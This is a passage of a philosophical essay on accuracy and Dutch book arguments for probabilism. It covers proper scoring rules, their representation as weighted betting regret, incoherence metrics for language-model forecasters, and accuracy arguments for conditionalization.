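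Hájek argued that the accuracy argument, like the betting argument, has a mirror image that favours incoherence unless something breaks the symmetry. If every coherent agent could also have adopted credences that were more accurate whatever happened, the fact that incoherent agents could do so would give them no reason to be coherent. Joyce had not adequately ruled this out in 1998, as he later conceded. The second part of Predd and colleagues' theorem rules it out, and Pruss notes in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that propriety alone is enough to show that no coherent set of credences dominates another. In this respect the accuracy argument fares better than the simplest betting argument, because incoherent agents can make sure gains from fair bets that coherent agents cannot, whereas both kinds of agent can be more accurate than some other agent in every outcome.

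Defenders also need a cautious version of the dominance premise. If someone could have any sum of money they named, a larger sum would always have been better, but it would be harsh to call every choice irrational. Under the usual premise, therefore, an option is irrational only if an undominated option dominates it. By the theorem, the coherent credences that dominate an incoherent set are themselves undominated.

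The accuracy theorem guarantees that no alternative is more accurate than coherent credences in every possible world, but only among credences in the same claims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent with credence 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation has a total Brier penalty of 0.5, while an agent with credence 0.5 in the claim and no opinion about its negation has a penalty of 0.25. Averaging the penalties removes this advantage, but then an agent whose only opinion is certainty in a tautology gets the best possible score. Jennifer Carr, who first raised the problem, compares it to the problem in ethics of comparing populations of different sizes. The theorem shows how to improve an agent's credences in a given set of claims, but it doesn't settle which claims the agent should have opinions about.

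The theorem also assumes the laws of classical logic. If "rain" and "no rain" could both be true, (1, 1) would be a possible outcome, and 0.6 and 0.5 would be a weighted average of the possible outcomes, so no other credences would dominate them. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, argues that considerations of truth alone cannot justify excluding such outcomes. The assumption is harmless for most purposes, but it means the argument derives the laws of probability from both accuracy and classical logic.

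### The choice of score

The accuracy argument depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Suppose that exactly one of three claims is true, and measure inaccuracy by the absolute difference between credence and truth value. An agent with credence 1/3 in each claim has a penalty of 2/3 for the true claim and 1/3 for each false one, or 4/3 in total. An agent with credence 0 in all three has a total penalty of 1. This holds whichever claim is true, so an incoherent set of credences dominates the coherent set that seems most sensible.

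Paul Horwich and Patrick Maher have both defended absolute error as a measure of epistemic value, so Joyce needed a reason to exclude it. Under one of the axioms he proposed for measures of inaccuracy in 1998, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. His reason was that if a change in someone's credences does not improve their accuracy, a further change of the same size in the same direction should not improve it either. Maher replied that this shows only that the halfway set is no less accurate than the others, a weaker condition that absolute error satisfies. He concludes in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the axioms are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

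In 2010, Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead gave conditions that only the Brier score satisfies. The most powerful is that inaccuracy increases with the straight-line distance between an agent's credences and the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that they give no reason to measure distance that way. Using the distance a taxi would cover on a grid of streets leads back to absolute error.

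A single correct score would also have solved a problem raised by Aaron Bronfman. If many scores are legitimate, the credences that dominate an incoherent agent's own under one score may risk a very high penalty under another. The agent would know that its credences were dominated under every score, but if no replacement was safe under all of them, it might reasonably keep the credences it had. The problem doesn't arise for the Brier and log scores in the rain example, since 0.55 and 0.45 dominate under both, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that different scores will share a dominating alternative.

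### Arguments for strict propriety

Joyce came to think that his original axioms were poorly justified and stronger than he needed. *Accuracy and Coherence* focuses instead on strict propriety. In it, Joyce adapts an argument from Allan Gibbard about modest credences, which assign some alternative a higher expected accuracy than their own. Modest credences therefore give the person who holds them a reason not to rely on them. Joyce likens holding such credences to believing a claim while also believing that one doesn't believe it.

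Some credences are clearly reasonable, so a good score should not make them modest. Someone who knows that a die is fair should be 5/6 confident, for each face, that it will not come up. Under absolute error, they would expect to be more accurate if they were certain of all six claims, even though one of them must be false. Among scores that raise the absolute error to a fixed power, only the Brier score, which squares it, avoids making reasonable credences modest.

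Joyce appeals to objective chance to cover every coherent set of credences. He argues that, for any such set, someone could learn that its numbers are the chances, and the only rational response would be to adopt them. If a score let someone with these credences expect an alternative set to score equally well, she could switch without new evidence, so her credences would not be the only rational response. Hájek objects that some coherent credences, such as those about mathematics or ethics, could not be chances. The argument may also prove too much. A mischievous god might convince an agent that some incoherent credences are the only rational response to her evidence. If she should then adopt them, the same reasoning would protect those credences from domination. The natural reply, that only coherent credences can be the rational response, assumes what the argument is supposed to establish.

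Williams and Pettigrew give a different argument, which uses neither expectations nor chances. It develops Ramsey's remark that the best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Williams and Pettigrew require that the most accurate agent, among those who each assign the same credence to every claim on a list, be the one whose credence equals the proportion of the claims that are true. If two of three claims are true, the best uniform credence should be 2/3, as it is under the Brier score. Under absolute error, however, a uniform credence of x has a penalty of 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x, which is lowest when x is 1. Among continuous, additive scores, only the strictly proper ones pass this test for every list.

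This seems a better foundation than the appeal to modesty, because the test compares credences with actual frequencies and doesn't start from a coherent agent's point of view. Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein reach the same family of scores from practical considerations, by averaging the results of the many decisions a credence might lead to.

### An incoherent agent's reply

John Norton objects that strict propriety unfairly favors coherent credences. It guarantees that every coherent set of credences has the best expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same credences, but it guarantees nothing similar for incoherent ones. Norton thought the discussion could go no further because incoherent credences yield no satisfactory expectations. Pruss disagrees, and describes a non-probabilist who can calculate something like an expected value from incoherent credences.

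The method starts with an option's lowest possible payoff. For each higher possible payoff, the agent adds the increase over the next lowest one, multiplied by its credence that the payoff will be at least that high. If the agent's credences are coherent, the result is the ordinary expected value. The agent must give certain truths credence 1 and impossible claims credence 0, and must never be more confident of a claim than of something it entails, but its credences need not add up as probabilities do.

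Suppose the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 uses this method. It values the rain ticket at 60 cents and the no-rain ticket at 50 cents, but it values the pair at a dollar, because the lowest possible payoff is a dollar and no outcome pays more. After buying the rain ticket for 60 cents, it will refuse to pay 50 cents for the other, since that would guarantee a loss of 10 cents. The agent rejects the package principle and evaluates its holdings as a whole. Pruss proves that such an agent always prefers an option that pays more in every outcome, so it cannot prefer a certain loss to not betting.

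This agent can agree that anyone with reasonable credences should not expect other credences to be more accurate. But it applies this principle to some incoherent credences too, because it thinks they are reasonable. Suppose that under some score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every outcome. If the agent evaluates accuracy the way it evaluates money, it will expect the alternative to be more accurate than its own credences, which violates the principle. It therefore concludes that the score is not a fair measure of accuracy.

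Pruss thinks a non-probabilist could still reject strict propriety or continuity, decide that no score measures accuracy satisfactorily, or deny that every coherent set of credences is reasonable. Some philosophers, for instance, think it irrational to give credence 0 to anything possible. If even one coherent set is unreasonable, the argument from modesty gives no reason to require strict propriety there. Pruss constructs a score that is strictly proper everywhere else and under which incoherent credences escape domination.

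However, Pruss proves that no score satisfying the non-probabilist's extended principle can always reward an agent for moving its credences closer to the truth. He tries to make this drawback acceptable with an example. Someone has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and a head injury lowers their credence in tails to 0.49. If the coin lands heads, their credence in tails is now closer to the truth and their credence in heads is unchanged, but Pruss doubts that they are better off. If accuracy means closeness to the truth, though, they are more accurate, whatever caused the change. Their lost consistency may be a defect, but it is strange to count it as inaccuracy, especially when defending the view that incoherence can be reasonable.

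Pruss concludes that the accuracy argument has some force for people undecided about incoherent credences, but little for a committed non-probabilist with an answer to the betting argument. This seems to describe the debate correctly, because the accuracy argument relies on a view of what accuracy is that an opponent can reject without contradiction.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem assumes additivity mainly for convenience. If Bob is 76, someone who is nearly sure that he is 77 seems more accurate than someone who is nearly sure that he is 27, but Pruss shows that additive scores cannot always reflect this when credences are incoherent. Pettigrew announced a version of the theorem without additivity, but his proof contained an error. Nielsen and Pruss then independently found correct proofs. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) shows that the theorem holds for any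 score that is strictly proper, and continuous for coherent credences.

Some plausible scores remain unacceptable even without the additivity requirement. Levinstein points out that the importance of a claim can depend on what happens. For example, someone's credences about a stranger's well-being matter much more to them if they meet the stranger and fall in love. A score that weights claims this way is not strictly proper, and the dominance argument fails for it.

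Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) gives the exact condition a score must meet for the theorem to hold. Some discontinuous scores meet this condition, including one that gives an infinite penalty to coherent agents who had credence 0 in what actually happened. The theorem fails for another of his examples, in which there are two possible outcomes and the score jumps as the credence in one of them passes one half. The jump leaves a gap in the scores that coherent agents can receive, and an incoherent agent whose score falls near the gap can be undominated.

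Infinite sets of claims pose a more serious problem. Scientists routinely use probability distributions over infinitely many possibilities, so an account of rational credence should cover them. But Nielsen shows that no strictly proper score exists for agents with a credence in every subset of an infinite set of possibilities. There are more coherent sets of credences than ways to assign a penalty to each possibility. Any score must therefore give at least two different coherent sets the same penalty in every outcome, so an agent with one of these sets cannot expect it to score better than the other.

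Nielsen proves both parts of the dominance theorem for infinite cases by weakening strict propriety. He requires each coherent set of credences to assign itself a strictly better expected score than it assigns any incoherent set, but allows ties with other coherent sets. He also assumes continuity and that each coherent set's penalty has an upper limit. He admits that he has no decisive argument for his weakened condition, and critics can object that it builds in a bias towards coherence. Interesting scores that satisfy all his conditions are hard to construct. De Finetti's betting argument avoids these difficulties because it applies to credences in any set of claims, finite or infinite. The difference matters little in practice for an agent that states only finitely many probabilities, but it weakens the claim that accuracy explains every rule of rational belief.

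### Accuracy and evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that credences more accurate than an agent's own may fit its evidence worse. Suppose an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, any credences that dominate these must change the credence in heads. The coherent ones lower it to between about 0.526 and 0.570. If rational credences must match the evidence, the agent cannot rationally adopt any of the dominating credences, and it is unclear why their existence should count against the credences it has.

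In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2013) replies by considering four ways to understand the goal of matching credences to evidence. On one, evidence imposes side constraints, which limit the credences an agent may choose however accurate the alternatives might be. He has also argued that the demands of evidence follow from accuracy. In his argument for matching credences to known chances, he counts credences as irrational if some particular alternative has higher expected accuracy under every chance distribution the agent considers possible.

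This test gives a sensible answer for the coin. Because chances are probabilities, a 0.7 chance of heads means a 0.3 chance of tails. Given these chances, the agent's credences of 0.7 and 0.6 have an expected Brier penalty of 0.51, while credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which match the evidence completely, have one of 0.42. The credences of 0.7 and 0.3 don't dominate the agent's own, because they do worse if the coin lands tails. The simple dominance argument therefore correctly shows that the agent's credences are faulty, but the credences that dominate them are not the best replacement.

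This reply works because the evidence in the example consists of chances, which already obey the laws of probability. Easwaran and Fitelson's objection would be stronger if a body of evidence could support a claim to degree 0.7 and its negation to degree 0.6. Someone who believes such evidence exists will see a real conflict between accuracy and evidence, but someone who thinks evidential support is itself a kind of probability will not.

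## How scoring rules and bets are connected mathematically

The betting argument appeals to money and the accuracy argument to truth, yet both proofs use the coherent credences nearest to the agent's own. On a third view, this is because both arguments describe the same fact, that a strictly proper score measures how well an agent would do by using a credence to decide which tickets to buy. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, credits Leonard Savage's 1971 work with observing that, for a single claim, facing a proper score is equivalent to choosing how much to buy from a continuous schedule of offers. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper score, and every simple choice between two options, as special cases.

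### Scores as regret

Suppose an agent can buy a ticket for t dollars that pays one dollar if it rains. An agent with credence x in rain buys the ticket if x is greater than t and otherwise refuses it. If the agent refuses and it rains, the agent misses a profit of 1 − t dollars. If the agent buys and it does not rain, the agent loses t dollars. These amounts are the agent's regret, the difference between what it got and what it would have got from the better choice.

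The agent may not know which price it will face. Let m(t) be the weight of price t, which combines how likely that price is with how much money is at stake there. If it rains, the agent regrets refusing the tickets priced above x. If it stays dry, it regrets buying the ones priced below x. The weighted totals are

penalty if the claim is true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt

penalty if the claim is false = ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt.

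Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses this representation, which he takes from Schervish, to explain why scores should be proper. An agent with credence p thinks it should buy every ticket priced below p and refuse every ticket priced above p. It therefore expects to choose best at every price by acting on its own credence. Acting on another credence, x, would change its choices only at prices between x and p, and each changed choice is worse in expectation by the gap between p and the price. If every range of prices has some weight, any other credence has a higher expected penalty, so the score is strictly proper.

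The reasoning also runs backwards. Write g₁(x) and g₀(x) for the penalties when the claim is true and when it is false, and suppose that both are smooth. If the score is proper, the expected penalty p g₁(x) + (1 − p) g₀(x) is lowest at x = p, so its slope there is zero:

p g₁′(p) + (1 − p) g₀′(p) = 0.

It follows that −g₁′(p)/(1 − p) and g₀′(p)/p have the same value, which we call m(p). If certainty in the truth carries no penalty, integrating gives back the two formulas above. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek states the general theorem that a score for a single claim is continuous and strictly proper exactly when it has such a representation with positive weight on every interval of prices.

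The problem with absolute error, the rule that rewards exaggeration, is that no single collection of tickets produces both of its penalties, 1 − x and x. In the formulas, the first penalty requires a weight of 1/(1 − t) at price t, and the second requires a weight of 1/t. These weights are equal only at a price of one half.

### Which weights give which score

If every price has weight 2, the first integral is (1 − x)² and the second is x², which together give the Brier score. Any other constant weight gives a multiple of it. Levinstein describes a bet in which an agent's expected regret in dollars equals its Brier score. The agent is offered a ticket that pays two dollars if the proposition is true, at a price drawn at random between zero and two dollars. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain has an expected regret of 16 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it does not, matching its Brier penalties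 of 0.16 and 0.36.

With weights of 1/(t(1 − t)), the integrals become −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the log score. These weights are 4 at a price of 50 cents and about 101 at a price of one cent, so the log score gives far more weight to choices about very unlikely or very likely claims. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, gives the most weight to prices near 50 cents.

A theory of accuracy based on tickets also covers any other choice between two options whose values depend on whether one claim is true, because these choices have the same structure. In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 1 unit of value if she takes an umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she takes it and the day is dry. Without it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if the day is dry. Her regret is therefore 3 if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she takes it and the day is dry. A ticket that costs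 2 and pays 5 if it rains would give her the same regrets. She should take the umbrella, or buy the ticket, if her credence in rain is above 2/5.

On this account, the right score for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face. Levinstein thinks something like the spherical score suits his credence in rain, because his plans depend on whether rain is more likely than not, and hardly ever on whether its probability is above 5%. The log score is better suited to the claim that his house will burn down within a year, since credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 justify very different spending on insurance. It is still imperfect, because it distinguishes sharply between one in a million and one in ten million, and no decision of his is likely to depend on that difference.

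### Choices at only a few prices

Strict propriety requires some weight on every range of prices. Suppose sellers offer tickets only at 25 cents and 75 cents. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain buys both tickets at the lower price and refuses both at the higher one. Agents with credences of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.7 and 0.7, do the same. Credences that lie between the same two neighbouring prices lead to the same purchases, so this kind of incoherence costs the agent nothing. The score is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper, and the dominance theorem does not apply.

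A reward for picking the right yes-or-no answer, which is common in reinforcement learning, corresponds to betting at a single price of one half. The agent does best to answer yes whenever its credence is above one half, so the reward does not distinguish between credences of 0.51 and 0.99. It also does not rule out contradictory answers. An agent that answers yes to both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" always gets exactly one right. Consistent answers would get either two right or none, so they do not dominate the contradictory ones.

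### Accuracy dominance as a sure loss

When every price has weight, the representation turns accuracy dominance into a loss on bets. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent, and the nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45. Agents with these two sets of credences differ only over rain tickets priced between 55 and 60 cents and no-rain tickets priced between 45 and 50 cents, which the incoherent agent buys and the coherent agent refuses. The average prices in these ranges are 57.5 and 47.5 cents, so a pair of tickets costs $1.05 on average and pays one dollar. With the Brier score's weight of 2, each five-cent range contains 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of a ticket, so the incoherent agent loses a tenth of five cents, or $0.005, whether or not it rains. The coherent credences lower the Brier penalty by the same amount, 0.005, in both outcomes.

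The same calculation works for every continuous strictly proper score, with that score's weights in place of 2. If one agent's credences score better than another's in every outcome, the trades on which the two agents disagree form a package that loses the second agent money in every outcome. A ticket that the first agent would buy and the second would refuse counts as a sale by the second. The second agent considers each trade favourable, because it buys below its credence and sells above it.

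De Finetti's betting argument and his argument from the Brier score lead to the same concept of coherence. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other strictly proper scores can replace the Brier score and preserve this equivalence.

### Betting profit as a distance

Both arguments can also be used to measure how incoherent an agent is. The betting measure is based on the profit a bettor can guarantee. Since doubling every stake doubles that profit, Andrews and Sarkar require the sizes of the stakes, ignoring whether the bettor buys or sells, to add up to at most one. Their arbitrage profit is the largest gain a bettor can guarantee under this cap. For example, if an agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two claims, exactly one of which is true, the bettor sells the agent half a ticket on each, collects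 55 cents, pays out 50 and keeps 5.

This arbitrage profit equals the distance between the agent's credences and the closest coherent credences, where distance is the largest difference on any single claim. In the rain example, the closest coherent credences are (0.55, 0.45), which differ from the agent's by 0.05 on each claim.

One half of the proof is short. For any set of bets and any coherent credences q, the bettor's gain in the worst outcome is at most the average gain over outcomes, using the weights that yield q. That average is the sum, over claims, of the stake times the difference between q and the agent's credence. Since the stakes add up to at most one, the sum cannot exceed the greatest single difference, so the guaranteed profit is never more than the distance.

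To show that the bettor can achieve it, we can treat the problem as a game in which the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes. The bettor's expected gain is linear in each player's choice, so by a minimax theorem the order in which they choose does not affect the result. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the claim with the greatest difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes this difference smallest, which gives the distance. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a proof of this kind and credits the result to work from the early 2000s onwards.

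In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two, but it is 0.0334 higher. A bettor who puts a third of the stake on each of the three claims makes about 0.0111, a third of the error. This profit equals the distance to coherence, because moving each probability by about 0.0111 is just enough to make the three coherent.

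Finding the best bets is a linear programming problem, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the solution as a penalty for training or evaluating AI systems.

Konek warns against treating exploitability as a measure of how useful credences are. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. If he raises both credences to 0.35, or leaves heads alone and raises tails to 0.5, a bettor's guaranteed profit against him falls from 0.3 to 0.15. But given the known chances, his expected Brier penalty is 0.545 after the first change and 0.41 after the second. The second change also gives the lower expected penalty under every other strictly proper score, so it should lead to better decisions on average. The bettor's guaranteed profit does not reflect this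 difference because it does not depend on what Joshua knows about the coin.

### The logarithmic market maker

Replacing the cap on stakes with prices that move gives a different measure. Hanson designed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price as people buy or sell. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one, and receives the new probability's score minus the old one's. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.6 gains ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22, if it is false.

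Hanson shows that each such move is a series of tiny bets, each fair at the current price. The trader in the example buys about 0.41 tickets at an average price of 55 cents. The log score's weights, 1/(t(1 − t)), give the number of tickets for sale around each price t, so the market maker is actually selling the tickets that Schervish imagined. When several people trade in turn, the intermediate scores cancel, and the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last probabilities. Hanson prefers the logarithmic version because, when there are at least three possible outcomes, it is the only one that lets people bet on event A given event B without changing the probability of B.

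Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this market to measure incoherence. They treat a forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of logarithmic market makers, one for each question. Their arbitrage metric is the largest total profit an arbitrageur can guarantee by moving those prices freely.

For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, there is an exact formula. Suppose the arbitrageur moves the prices to p and 1 − p. Its profit is 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the claim is true and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it is false. Raising p increases the first and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. Solving for p gives

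profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues describe this as a trading profit, but it is also the largest improvement in total log score that switching to coherent credences can guarantee. For credences of 0.6 and 0.5, it is about 0.010, the same as the improvement in the accuracy argument from moving to the nearest coherent point under the log score. For the Brier score, the corresponding guaranteed improvement is the squared distance to the coherent set.

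### Large and small incoherence

The measures disagree about which violations are serious. The table gives three pairs of probabilities for a claim and its negation.

| Probabilities | Capped betting profit | Guaranteed Brier gain | Log-market profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

In each of the first two pairs, the sum of the probabilities differs from 1 by 0.1, and both pairs have the same capped profit and the same Brier gain. The log-market profit is more than five times as large for the second pair. Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive in many applications to treat the two pairs as equal. In the second pair, the negation has probability 0.01 when asked about directly and 0.11 when inferred from the claim, an elevenfold difference that could matter a lot to an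 insurer. Someone who only needs to know which side is more likely would care more about the first pair.

The third pair of credences is closer to coherence than the first, and the error in its total is a tenth as large. Its capped profit is also a tenth as large, but its log-market profit and Brier gain are only a hundredth as large. The capped profit is proportional to the error because a bettor with a fixed stake can place all of it at the stated prices. In the log market, each purchase moves the price towards coherence, so a smaller error means both a smaller margin on each ticket and fewer tickets to buy before the opportunity disappears. The log-market profit therefore shrinks with the square of the error, and the Brier gain does too for the same reason.

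If a training procedure penalises incoherence, the pressure on the agent's credences depends on the slope of the penalty. Let s be the amount by which the sum of the credences in a claim and its negation exceeds 1. The capped profit is s/2, which has a constant slope of 1/2, while the Brier gain is s²/2, which has a slope of s. A penalty based on the Brier gain therefore exerts less pressure as the credences approach coherence. If another part of the training pushes towards incoherence with a constant force, s will settle at a small positive value under this quadratic penalty, whereas a strong enough linear penalty based on the capped profit will hold s at zero.

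A weak response to small errors can also be an advantage. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another, which is no reason to discard it. They count a forecaster as failing a check only when the metric reaches 0.01, roughly the value for giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning. The log-market profit is a betting profit that grows quadratically, so the contrast between linear and quadratic penalties does not separate betting from accuracy.

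### One foundation or two

Levinstein concludes that accuracy matters because of its practical value. A score summarises what a credence is worth to someone who does not yet know which decisions they will face. This helps him answer two questions that trouble defenders of the accuracy argument, namely why scores should be strictly proper and which score is the right one. Scores should be strictly proper because an agent can rarely rule out any range of prices, and the right score is the one whose weights fit the decisions the agent expects to face. But his derivation assumes that the agent is already coherent, and he justifies this assumption with Dutch books, so the derivation explains why accuracy is valuable but is not an independent argument for coherence.

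Konek, following Pettigrew, extends the approach to incoherent agents. The theorem of Predd and colleagues implies that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are certain to have lower average regret. This gives a practical argument for probabilism that doesn't need a bookmaker. The extension assumes that an agent with credence x in rain weights the dry outcome by 1 − x, whatever its credence in no rain. Hedden questioned the same assumption in the betting argument, so that difficulty also applies to the new argument.

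Defenders of the accuracy argument can accept all the mathematics and reject the conclusion, because a penalty can equal a sum of regrets without regret being what makes inaccuracy bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they appeal to the purely epistemic value of credences, not to the outcomes of the choices that credences lead to. For example, if an agent only ever sees prices of 25 and 75 cents, the pragmatist has no complaint about its credences of 0.6 and 0.5, but the accuracy theorist still thinks they are needlessly far from the truth. Because accuracy theorists don't appeal to practical outcomes, they must explain where their numbers come from, whereas the pragmatist's numbers are amounts of money or utility. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* identifies the assumption that epistemic loss can be measured numerically as one that underlies the accuracy theorists'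 whole approach.

Those who treat a Dutch book as evidence of inconsistent valuation can reply that they never needed scores, because the inconsistency exists whatever prices the agent expects. They may welcome the representation as showing that accuracy dominance is a kind of sure loss. But it matters who chooses the prices for those who worry about actual bookmakers. Random prices cost the agent half a cent on average, because most tickets fall outside the ranges where its incoherence affects its choices. A bookmaker who knows the agent's credences will offer only tickets on which the agent loses, and as many as the agent will buy.

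The case for a single foundation is strongest when the same weights measure both accuracy and practical value, which is not guaranteed. Konek considers an agent with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. The spherical score measures the agent's accuracy, and the log score measures its practical success. Some small changes towards coherence are certain to improve the first score and some are certain to improve the second, but none is certain to improve both.

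## Changing beliefs in response to evidence

The laws of probability constrain an agent's credences at any one time, but not how those credences should change when the agent learns something. An agent could obey these laws at every moment and still swing at random from near certainty of a claim to near certainty of its negation. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns E and nothing more should replace its credence in any claim A with its old credence in A given E, which is its old credence in "A and E" divided by its old credence in E.

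Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that the barometer will fall tonight, and credence 0.1 that it will fall and rain will follow tomorrow. Its credence in rain given a fall is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so conditionalization requires it to adopt that credence in rain if the barometer falls. The agent plans to move to 0.6 instead. Its credences tonight and its planned credences for tomorrow are each coherent, so any fault must lie in the relation between them.

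### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis and Paul Teller showed how a bookmaker can exploit such a plan. With numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent makes these bets, each fair by its credences at the time:

- Tonight it pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.
- Tonight it also sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If the barometer does not fall, this bet is off and the agent returns the 50 cents.
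- If the barometer falls, it then pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

The table gives the agent's gains and losses in cents.

| Outcome | Barometer ticket | Rain ticket sold | Rain ticket bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Fall, then rain | +8 | −50 | +40 | −2 |
| Fall, then no rain | +8 | +50 | −60 | −2 |

If the barometer falls, the agent buys back for 60 cents what it sold for 50. The barometer ticket covers that 10-cent loss, but not the 2 cents the agent paid for the ticket. If the agent had planned to move to 0.4 instead, the bookmaker would have swapped the buyer and seller in the two rain bets.

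The price of the conditional ticket follows from the agent's ordinary prices. Selling it has the same effect as selling two ordinary tickets, one for 10 cents that pays a dollar on "fall and rain" and one for 40 cents that pays 50 cents on "no fall." The argument therefore uses the package principle again and is open to the same objections.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves that an agent that plans to conditionalize cannot be led into a sure loss by bets made at different times. Any bet the agent would make after learning E is equivalent to a bet conditional on E that it would make beforehand. If bets made over time guaranteed a loss, equivalent bets made at a single time would too, and a coherent agent never accepts such bets.

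Unlike the original Dutch book, the scheme requires the agent to know that it will learn exactly one item from a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, here "fall" and "no fall". The bookmaker must also know how the agent will respond, because tonight's rain bet depends on whether tomorrow's credence will be above or below 0.5. If an agent with no fixed rule happens to move to 0.4, and the bookmaker still sells it the last ticket at 40 cents, the agent finishes 18 cents ahead. So the argument works only against agents with a known rule, not those that change their minds erratically. As with the original Dutch book, the loss counts against the agent only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does.

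### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended the rule without appealing to bets. They scored each plan for responding to evidence by the accuracy of the credences it would lead to, and argued that an agent should expect conditionalising to be the most accurate plan, judging by the credences it has before the evidence arrives.

Let c be those earlier credences. The expected penalty of a plan is a sum over the things the agent might learn:

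Σ c(E) × (expected penalty of the planned credences after E, calculated from c given E).

A plan can specify any credences for each E, so the agent can minimise each term separately. The credences c given E form a probability distribution, so under a strictly proper score each term is lowest when the agent adopts them, which is conditionalization. Any other plan has a higher expected penalty, unless it differs from conditionalization only after evidence to which the agent gave zero credence.

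In the barometer case, the agent's credence conditional on a fall is 0.5. Relative to that conditional credence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for adopting a credence of 0.5 and 0.26 for adopting 0.6. Since the agent gives a fall only a 0.2 chance, planning to adopt 0.6 instead of 0.5 after a fall raises its overall expected penalty by 0.002.

Peter Brown published a practical version of this argument in 1976. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out his proof, which has the same structure but replaces the score with the utility of whatever the agent would choose after updating. The two proofs are even more alike because scores are linked to ticket prices. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 will buy rain tickets priced between 50 and 60 cents, which it would have refused before. At the Brier score's weight of 2, that range holds a fifth of a ticket, and by the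 agent's original probability it overpays by an average of 5 cents per ticket. Its expected loss is therefore $0.01, equal to the difference between the expected scores of 0.26 and 0.25.

Both proofs evaluate the plan using credences that the agent may no longer have when it carries the plan out. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that once the agent has learned E, its old credences don't reflect all of its evidence, so it is not obvious why it should still consult them. They add that an agent can consistently do something with a low expected value, such as playing the lottery, and that this sometimes ends well. In this example, a credence of 0.6 will be more accurate than 0.5 whenever rain follows the fall.

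The proof also requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, and in ordinary learning they often aren't. In the Monty Hall game, a contestant picks door 1 of three, and a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door from the other two. "Door 2 is empty" and "door 3 is empty" can both be true. Suppose he opens door 3. Conditionalizing on door 3 being empty raises the contestant's credence in door 1 to 1/2, but conditionalizing on the host's having shown her that it is empty leaves her credence at 1/3, assuming he chooses at random when doors 2 and 3 are both empty. Miriam Schoenfield proved that in such cases the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having received the evidence, which gives the contestant a credence of 1/3.

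### Dominance for a prior and a plan together

Pettigrew and Briggs wanted an argument that doesn't rely on the agent's own expectations. They scored the prior credences and the plan as a package, adding the penalty for the agent's current credences to the penalty for its later ones. They proved that, under continuous, additive and strictly proper scores, if the agent plans to do anything other than conditionalize on its prior, some other package has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No package dominates a coherent prior combined with a plan to conditionalize.

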